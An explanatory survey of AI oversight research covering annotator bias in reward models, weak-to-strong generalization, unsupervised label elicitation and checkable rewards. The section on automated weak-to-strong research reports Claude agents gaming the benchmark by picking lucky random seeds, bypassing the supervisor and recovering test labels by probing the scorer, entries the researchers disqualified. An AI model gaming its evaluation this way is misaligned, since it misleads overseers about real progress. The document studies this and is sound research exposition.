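Assistants have become more useful over years of training on human preferences, as the quality-and-appearance model predicts. Even if annotators gave appearance as much weight as quality, the best of 100 answers would gain 1.77 in quality, or 71% of what perfect judges could achieve. A biased reward still improves quality as long as quality meaningfully affects the score and improving appearance takes little away from quality.

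Shared errors are probably small when annotators can spot a flaw in the time they have. Most people can tell whether an answer is in the right language, follows the requested format or addresses the question. Shared errors are likely larger on popular misconceptions, facts that nobody checks, long documents and programs that fail only on unusual inputs. The results on misconceptions fit this, since both people and the reward model became less reliable as the questions got harder. So preference training can make an assistant much better at following instructions while making its mistakes harder to notice.

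Higher ratings alone don't show what further optimization has rewarded. Suppose training makes answers longer by adding facts, and annotators rate them higher. If the added facts are correct and useful, true quality has improved. If they are useless but most people like them anyway, the policy has moved closer to the most common judgment without getting better. If they appeal only to the annotators who labeled the data, perhaps because their instructions emphasized thoroughness, the policy has learned that pool's habits, and a new pool wouldn't rate its answers higher.

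As models improve, optimization also rewards appearance more relative to quality. Suppose a strong model's answers are nearly all good, so quality varies only a quarter as much between answers as before, while appearance varies just as much. With the same annotators and reward model, the highest-scoring of 100 answers now gains 0.28 in quality and 2.24 in appearance.

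## Can a strong model learn more than its weak supervisor knows?

A strong model often can, if it learned most of what the task requires during pretraining and the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy. The supervisor's labels then mainly show the model which of its abilities to use.

This is difficult to test with people as supervisors, because annotators can't easily check a model that knows more than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small language model, whose errors are easy to count because the researchers have better labels than it does. Their procedure was:

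1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on reference labels, which the experiment treats as correct. This model is the weak supervisor, and it then labels new examples.
2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on reference labels, to see how well it could have done.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student's score between the other two:

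PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (reference-trained model − weak supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on reference labels. In one test, the image classifier AlexNet labeled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger model trained on those labels reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on reference labels reached 74.9%, so its PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. A higher PGR doesn't necessarily mean a better model. A second student reached only 60.7% but had a PGR of 0.58, because training on reference labels would have raised its accuracy only to 63.7%.

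### Results on three kinds of task

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 datasets into yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects. Students almost always beat their supervisors. Large students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the student and the supervisor.

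In the chess task, models had to find the best next move in Lichess puzzles. PGR could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and it fell as students got larger. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so beating the supervisor doesn't show that the training helped. Using models of intermediate size, each labeling data for the next, improved the results.

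Results were worst in reward modeling, the task closest to RLHF. The data were human comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size. It rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the student learned beforehand to predict the text of the answers, without seeing which ones people preferred. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They leave open why results were so much worse in reward modeling than in the language tasks.

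### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

On the language tasks, the most successful change was an auxiliary confidence loss, which strengthens the student's own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂).

CE is cross-entropy, f is the student's probability for the positive label, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. This is the same as training on the blended target (1 − α) × f_w + α × f̂.

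Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 30% with a strength of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, where the 1 is the student's rounded prediction, and the pull shrinks to 0.075. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns something about the task before its own predictions count. The rounding cutoff is set so that half of each batch is positive, which suits datasets with equal numbers of each label.

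With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students. That makes sense, because the loss adds no outside information. It relies on the student's confident predictions being better than the supervisor's labels, and when those predictions are wrong, it reinforces them.

Methods designed for random label noise helped much less. Burns and colleagues tried dropout and a loss function built to resist noisy labels, and neither improved results significantly. A weak supervisor's errors depend on the item, so they can form consistent patterns that these methods cannot separate from correct ones.

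### How much of the supervisor's error students copy

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. For example, suppose a supervisor labels 70 of 100 items correctly and the student agrees with it on 85. At most 70 of those agreements can be on correct labels, so the student has copied at least 15 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

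The student copies more of its supervisor's errors as training continues. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once. Since every example was new, the student must have been learning general patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing individual labels.

Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modeling and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires reference labels. Held-out weak labels are less reliable for this because they contain the same mistakes as the training labels, so a student that copies those mistakes scores higher on them.

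Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, which was surprising because they had more capacity to copy them. The trend was strongest on items where the supervisor was wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

An appendix tests whether the type of error matters. The researchers flipped enough correct labels to match a weak supervisor's accuracy, varying which labels they flipped. Some versions flipped labels at random, while others flipped those for the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the items on which a reference-trained model was least confident or most confidently right. PGR varied widely even though every version had the same accuracy. Students learned the longest-prompt errors much faster than a small model's errors, while with random flips they often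 kept improving throughout training.

A simpler experiment with science questions separated the two kinds of error. The supervisors were linear classifiers that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce their labels exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors were random, the student did much better than its labels. The researchers then randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because training removed the random errors but kept the errors the student could reproduce.

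The most extreme version put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, with a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The prompt looks like a sycophancy test in which agreeing with the stated opinion always matched the training label.

### Why a student can beat the labels it fits

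It is odd that a model trained only to match certain labels should end up better than they are. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain it for models that predict numbers and measure error by the average squared difference. Let g be the correct function, w the supervisor's and s the student's. Training picks s as the function closest to w among all those the student can represent. The theorem needs two assumptions. The student must be able to represent the truth g, and its set of functions must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds when fine-tuning changes only a linear last layer. Then

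student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student and the supervisor after training.

The proof is geometric:

1. Because the set is convex, a small step from s toward the truth g stays inside it.
2. That step can't lead closer to w, since s is already the closest function to w in the set.
3. The directions from s to g and from s to w must therefore be at least 90 degrees apart.
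4. In a triangle with an angle that wide, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the other two squares. The supervisor's error is therefore at least the student's error plus the misfit.

When the student's functions form a linear space, the inequality becomes an equality, and we can split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. Suppose a supervisor overrates long answers and reacts erratically to punctuation, and the student's features capture length but not punctuation. The student will learn to overrate long answers, but it won't learn the erratic reactions to punctuation.

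| Error the student can't represent | Error it can represent | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Both supervisors are equally accurate, but a student of the first ends up with a quarter of the error.

Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in simulations and in tests on real molecules, where small models supervised a larger one in predicting properties such as solubility. On one dataset, though, the theorem put the best student's error at no more than about 0.90, but its measured error was 1.07. The student probably couldn't represent the truth perfectly, and it saw only a limited sample. Even so, the student with the lowest predicted error was the most accurate of the eight.

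A large misfit isn't evidence of improvement by itself. When the researchers had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. It also did so when they pretrained the larger model on too little data, which left it with worse features than the smaller one. Disagreement with the supervisor indicates improvement only if the student can represent the truth, which can't be determined from weak labels.

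The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to cross-entropy, but only if training minimizes the KL divergence in the reverse of the usual direction, which weights differences by the student's probabilities instead of the supervisor's. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the language-task experiments, though the intuition behind it may.

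### Why larger students don't copy everything

The theory seems to predict that larger students copy more, since they can represent more of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues would expect this if weak labels were unlimited, with students eventually imitating the supervisor perfectly and PGR falling to zero. Something in their experiments must have kept the larger students from using their full capacity to imitate.

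Regularization is one possible reason a student can outperform its supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. A supervisor with too small a penalty fits some of the noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can reduce that noise. If the supervisor's penalty is already at or above the best value, a student trained with the same kind of penalty can't outperform it. A student with a different kind of penalty can still outperform a perfectly tuned supervisor if that penalty suits the task better, for instance by restraining less important features more strongly.

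Pretraining is the other mechanism they analyze. Suppose the correct answer has an easy part specific to the task and a hard part shared by many tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. In their model of a simple two-layer network, a student learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels and keeps the hard part from pretraining. Similarly, labels from a supervisor that judges code by crude signs might be enough for a student to identify the task as finding bugs, which it can already do.

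Limiting the number of weak labels can also help the student. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give the supervisor and the student the same linear model, with no regularization penalty and no early stopping. The student still beats the supervisor if the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. It learns too little about the task from fewer labels and picks up the supervisor's noise from more. They cite a 2025 study of language models in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually erased the student's advantage. In their second model, where the student has more features than the supervisor, extra labels can help or hurt, depending on the conditions.

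More labels always help when annotators make random errors, because their errors vary from label to label. A trained supervisor's errors may have begun as random noise in its own training data, but they are now fixed in its weights and recur on every similar item, so the student can't distinguish them from shared error.

### Choosing supervisors and labels

If students filter out some errors and inherit others, accuracy is a poor way to choose a supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this for linear students that learn from several supervisors. A student that can't represent part of the truth has some extra error however good its labels are. If that adds 2, the student's error is 3 with the first supervisor in the table above and 6 with the second. The paper's example has the same numbers, and its supervisors have an average error of 5 in both cases. In the second case,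 the student is less accurate than the labels it was trained on.

Weighting supervisors by accuracy can therefore give almost no weight to the best teacher, if its errors are large but of a kind the student does not learn. In a simulated group of supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when errors had no particular direction.

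Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data and disagreements among supervisors can't reveal an error that all the supervisors share. This limits how well developers can judge supervisors by their disagreements, as Dawid-Skene does with annotators. Suppose three supervisors score an answer 6, 7 and 8. Their errors are −1, 0 and 1 if the correct score is 7, but 1, 2 and 3 if it is 5. The disagreements are the same in both cases, and more unlabeled answers don't help if the supervisors' errors on them shift by the same amount. In one of the paper's examples, two situations produce the same unlabeled data, but a student of the first supervisor has a squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other.

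A fairly small number of correct labels can settle the matter. With m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most

v × (m − 1) / n,

where v is an upper limit on the average squared label. With five supervisors, v = 1 and 400 correct labels, the loss is at most 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has, so choosing among supervisors can take far fewer correct labels than training the student from scratch. These results cover squared loss and linear learners, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

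Burns and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the student on weak labels first improved a linear classifier trained on its features with correct labels. The classifier was 72% accurate using the student's original features and 78% accurate after the fine-tuning, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the student entirely on correct labels. Although the weak labels were often wrong, training on them had made the right answer easier to read from the student's features.

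Another option is to choose which of the supervisor's labels to use. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether the supervisor's answer is right. Training this network requires correct labels, but they can come from a different dataset with the same question format. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest predicted accuracy. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler filter that kept the labels the supervisor was most confident in, but it helped only when the supervisor's labels were very inaccurate.

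The table shows accuracy for some of the largest students that Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested. The last three columns give accuracy after training on unfiltered weak labels, on trusted weak labels, and on reference labels.

| Student and task | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered | Trusted | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
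| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, chess puzzles | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2-13B, chess puzzles | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Filtering came close to reference labels in the first two rows and beat them in the third, but the last row shows that it doesn't always work. In mathematics, unfiltered labels had already produced most of the gain. The trust scores also became less reliable when the researchers applied them to a different question format, for example from multiple-choice to chess.

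PGR counts whatever the student could already do as a gain from weak supervision. In the first row, the student had a PGR of (73.8 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1), or 0.81, before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's score. By that measure, training on unfiltered labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement, and trusted labels recovered 96%.

### AI agents working on the problem

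PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, so it is a convenient target for automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude copies reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

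Several of their methods use the strong model's own opinions to correct the weak labels. One of these, which had a PGR of 0.78, works as follows:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which answer is better. Use several prompts and both orders of the answers.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of pairs, given its confidence, the strong model's preference, and how stable that preference is across prompts.
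3. Combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's preference, using Bayes' rule, to get a probability for each answer.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to update the estimated error rates, and recalculate the probabilities. Do this twice.

This is close to Dawid-Skene, but with error rates that vary by item and the strong model's prediction as the prior. Suppose the supervisor prefers answer A and is right on 70% of pairs like this one, while the strong model gives A a 20% chance of being better. The odds for A are (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.58, which is a probability of 37%, so the training label leans toward B. If the supervisor were right on 90% of such pairs, A's probability would be 69%. But if both models overrate long answers, they will make the same mistake, and the correction will make the wrong label more certain.

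The agents also found shortcuts. On a mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the supervisor and had the student pick that answer. On a coding task, agents ran the programs against tests, or worked out which language model had written each program and how often that model's programs were right. They also selected random seeds that happened to score well, and recovered some test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

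The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune even the legitimate methods to the test set. Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The only other method tested on new tasks reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

The researchers then tried the label-correction method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within noise. Wen and colleagues blame the first step, where the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for an immediate choice of A or B, and letting it reason first might work better. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the research post, it was the one with a PGR of 0.78. The team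 tried only one idea at this scale, so the result is weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

### PGR with noisy reference labels

PGR treats the reference labels as correct, but preference data has no labels known to be correct. Random mistakes in the test labels do little harm beyond requiring more test items, because symmetric flips shrink PGR's numerator and denominator by the same factor. For example, if the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, flipping 16% of the test labels changes these to 56.8%, 63.6% and 70.4%, and PGR is 0.5 both before and after.

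Mistakes in the reference labels used for training can raise PGR, because they make the reference-trained model worse. This may have contributed to the chess result in which trusted weak labels beat reference labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues examined moves that the supervisor chose and the filter kept, but that the dataset marked as wrong. The chess program Stockfish rated many of them above the reference move. Replacing these moves with the reference moves changed fewer than 5% of the labels and lowered the largest student's accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%. The student kept most of its advantage over the reference-trained model, so that advantage came mainly from which puzzles the filter kept.

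Shared errors distort PGR much more. Suppose the reference is the majority label, and most annotators get the same 10% of items wrong. The reference-trained model matches the reference label 90% of the time, whether that label is right or wrong. The student gives the true label 90% of the time in both cases, and the supervisor matches the reference 70% of the time.

| | Scored with reference labels | Scored with true labels |
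|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 70% | 66% |
| Student | 82% | 90% |
| Reference-trained model | 90% | 82% |
| PGR | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The student outperforms the model trained on the reference labels, even though scoring against those labels shows it recovering only 60% of the gap.

This could partly explain the low PGR in reward modeling, since the reference labels there were human preferences, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. The weak supervisor was also trained on human preferences, so it would have passed on simple biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and the student would have received credit for them. The experiment can't show whether any student avoided the errors that people share, because every score counts those errors as correct. The same is true of the automated research on chat preferences, to the extent that people supplied its test labels.

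### Do small models make the same mistakes as people?

Experiments with small supervisors can predict the results of human supervision only if students treat a small model's errors and a human's errors alike. Burns and colleagues suggest they may not, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so are good at predicting what people will think, including when people are wrong. They have had no comparable training in predicting small models. Human errors may therefore be easier to copy, and a larger student may copy more of them than a smaller one would. The experiment that put the supervisor's opinion in the prompt shows what happens when copying is as easy as possible.

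The errors that annotators share also look easy to learn. For example, reward models learn from annotators to favor long answers. This bias is more like the longest-prompt error, which students learned quickly, than like the errors of a small model.

Human labels contain some errors that a strong student may learn perfectly and others that it should avoid. It should avoid people's slips and inconsistencies, which are closer to the random flips that students easily overcame. Anthropic's early reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers who had trained it did, so some weak-to-strong generalization from people occurs.

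Pretraining could also make the published results too optimistic. The strong models had probably read good human answers to questions like those in the language tasks, so the labels only had to bring out knowledge that people had already written down, whereas nobody has written down what a superhuman model would need to know. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, since its students were pretrained on unlabeled images and still recovered about half the gap.

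People label easy items most reliably, so a developer might train only on those. Burns and colleagues tried this with correct labels for easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average but did no better on hard puzzles than without fine-tuning, and sometimes did slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, so whether this approach works seems to depend on the task.

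A direct test would use people as the weak supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children label data for a strong model. If the strong model copied the children's mistakes more often than it copied those of an equally accurate small model, the PGRs in these experiments would overstate what human supervision can achieve.

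## Where can signal come from when annotators' judgment runs out?

New signal can come from information already in the model, from outcomes a computer can check, and from people who have help judging. Each source removes some of the annotators' errors. A model's labels for its own data contain no errors from fatigue, a confident tone doesn't affect a proof checker's result, and people can often see a flaw once someone points it out. The errors that remain are mostly systematic.

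### Labels from the model itself

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) goes further than weak-to-strong training by leaving out the supervisor. In its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a pretrained model labels a dataset and then trains on its own labels.

ICM looks for labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that the model can guess each label from all the others, and logically consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other. The score of a set of labels is

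U = α × [sum over items of ln P(label | item, all other labels)] − contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. One of the paper's examples has two pairs of opposite claims. Either honesty or lying is more harmless, and either writing correct code or cheating on its tests is more harmless. If one claim in each pair is true, there are four consistent labelings. Two of them approve of one honest act and one dishonest act, so each label is a poor guide to the others. Of the remaining two, the model finds it more probable that honesty and correct code are the harmless options, so that labeling gets the highest score.

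A dataset of 2,000 items has far too many labelings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Pick about eight items and label them at random.
2. Pick another item, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given all the other labels.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent pair of labels for the two items and keep the best-scoring pair.
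4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it anyway with probability e^(change in U / T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, which takes two to four rounds per item on average.

Step 4 lets the search escape bad early labels. A change that lowers U by 2 is kept 82% of the time when T is 10, but only 14% of the time when T is 1. Step 3 is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is small. With α at its usual starting value of 50, a contradiction counts only about as much as a drop in one label's probability from 90% to 86%.

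Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Llama 3.1 models. In two tasks, the models judged whether solutions to school math problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) were correct. In the other two, they judged which of two assistant replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) and which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | Accuracy without labels | With ICM's labels | With other labels |
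|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference labels) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one annotator per pair) |
| Author's gender | about 65% | 79.7% | 80.5% (reference labels) |

ICM's labels beat the human labels on Alpaca, where the test labels were majority votes of four people. The result therefore suggests that ICM avoided some of the random error in single labels. It can't show whether ICM avoided errors that people share, a limit that also applies to the weak-to-strong experiment on preferences.

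The gender task has true labels, since the bloggers reported their own gender. Five annotators were right on 60% of test pairs and 53.8% of the 48 training pairs. Labels like these are easy to beat, because if the mistakes were random, all 48 together are worth less than one correct label by the earlier formula for flipped labels. ICM's more impressive result is coming within a point of the reference labels on a task where people barely beat guessing.

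ICM's mistakes also did less harm than random ones. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, models prompted with the corrupted labels did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's. One likely reason is that ICM's wrong labels are mistakes the model would have made anyway, so copying them does little harm.

ICM can't recover a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. When Wen and colleagues made a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. It might detect a false date in the longer Paris answer, but it can't infer that a particular developer wants short answers. The researchers accept that people still have to supply a task description or a set of principles.

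### Training an assistant on its own labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train reward models, and then assistants, but the two versions of their paper describe different experiments. In the first version, they used ICM to label about 6,000 comparisons from the data used to train Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000, and trained a final reward model on the result. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. A Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained with the ICM reward model won 60% of its head-to-head comparisons against one trained with the reward model based on human labels.

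The second version instead uses a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and 5,000 comparisons. The ICM reward model scored 79% on RewardBench, lower than its human-labeled counterpart. The two assistants performed about equally on average, but ICM's did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The later result is less favorable to ICM. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The human labels there still supplied information that the model couldn't produce by itself. In both versions, another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the comparisons measure the scores that model gave, not whether the answers were right.

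### Later tests of unsupervised labels

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) found that much simpler methods do nearly as well as ICM. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the untrained model and one prompted with many correct labels. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the examples must help by showing the model what the task is. Two of ICM's ingredients, consistency and bootstrapping, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Bootstrapping uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next.

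These results are for training sets of about 2,000 items. With about 30,000 items, training on correct labels added roughly ten more points of accuracy. The unsupervised methods gained much less, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a small training run mostly brings out what a model has already learned, while a large one also teaches it something new. If so, the model's own labels can replace the first few thousand human labels but not later ones.

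They also found problems with the original results. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the true labels to decide which answers belonged together. For a question about the largest European city that doesn't host its country's government, it required London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to be all true or all false. They can't all be true, so the rule reveals that all four are false. On the gender task, the untrained model was right about 75% of the time in their tests instead of 65%, so much less of the accuracy can be credited to ICM. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the code had labeled 256 items. Without correct labels to check against, a developer wouldn't know when to stop.

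A more basic problem is that many labelings are coherent. Suppose a model labels the longer answer in every pair as better. No two labels contradict each other, and anyone who notices the pattern can predict each label from the rest. Labeling by length therefore meets both of ICM's conditions just as well as labeling by truth does. The 2023 paper *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proved that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency condition of an earlier method. It also found that such methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the model's activations.

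*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests unsupervised elicitation methods when truth isn't the most prominent feature. In one test, a distraction was added to GSM8K by having a character in the prompt agree with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, which suggests that methods fail more when the distraction is more salient to the model.

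They also used a set of political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's predictions matched the labels for political leaning better than those for accuracy.

The unsupervised methods were also poor at recognizing malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe ones. A classifier trained on correct labels for an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, did much better on the same commands with a 70-billion-parameter model, but not with an 8-billion-parameter one. When a dataset mixed mathematics with political opinions, the unsupervised methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no true label, as about the mathematics.

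Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping as a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM and didn't test fine-tuning, so ICM itself might do somewhat better. But its score doesn't favor truth over another coherent feature. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed, because people would use these methods on exactly the tasks for which they have no correct labels.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, reports a more favorable test, in which ICM labeled everyday moral judgments with at least 81% accuracy on all four models tested. The reference labels record what crowdworkers thought, so the result shows that a model can reproduce common moral opinion without seeing their labels. That is useful, but it also shows how an error most people share can survive without annotators. The model learned from text that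 people wrote, and a popular misconception may be as coherent and salient in that text as the truth.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can also reward a model based on its own answers. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a point, so a majority vote among the model's answers replaces a vote among annotators.

Like other votes, it rewards the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Under the earlier formula for optimization with a KL penalty, rewarding the wrong answer at t = 5 raises its share to 99% and cuts the right answer's share to less than 1%. If the right answer had been slightly more common than the wrong one, its share would have risen to about 99% instead.

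He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that rewards based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers all work by strengthening its initial preferences. In their experiments, performance rose at first and later fell with every such method, though training on small datasets avoided the decline. When performance fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness.

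*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traced the collapse to wrong majority answers. The majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance fell, and removing the wrong ones kept training stable. A developer needs outside information to identify which answers are wrong.

The distinction between random and shared error also applies within a single model. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), every problem reinforces a bias that affects all answers in the same way, such as a preference for a certain number or format, while only the problem itself reinforces knowledge specific to it. Training didn't collapse when the researchers removed the shared part of the update, but did when they restored it.

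### Outcomes that a computer can check

For some tasks, a computer can check the result without human judgment, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof. The single-label ceiling doesn't apply to rewards based on these checks.

A proof from November 2026 shows how far this can go beyond human judgment. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is far too much for a person to read, but the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds:

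1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's official checker and several independently written ones accepted the proof.

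Only the first point depends on human judgment, and it concerns one short statement instead of 17 million lines.

The other checks rule out ways of satisfying the checker without proving the theorem. A proof could assume what it needs as an extra axiom, or use an altered library in which "Riemann hypothesis" is defined as something easier to prove. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were identical to the official copies. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a second check, in which an independent checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million declarations.

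A formal check doesn't measure whether anyone can understand a proof. Rubinstein's readable guide had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still rested on 13 unproved hypotheses. If a model is rewarded only for valid proofs, nothing pushes it to write proofs people can follow or to choose theorems people care about.

A checkable reward also provides no training signal when every attempt at a problem gets the same result. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p × (1 − p). That is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and zero when it always fails or always succeeds. Developers therefore need problems that are hard for the model but still within its ability.

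### What imperfect checkers reward

Most checkers are less strict than Lean. Unit tests run a program on selected inputs, so a wrong program can pass if it fails only on other inputs. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones. Correct and incorrect programs that pass earn the same reward, so training makes both more common by the same factor. With strong optimization the model always passes, but the share of its programs that are correct depends on where it started:

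| Correct before training | Wrong but passing before training | Correct after training | Wrong but passing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 91% | 9% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 47% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 9% | 91% |

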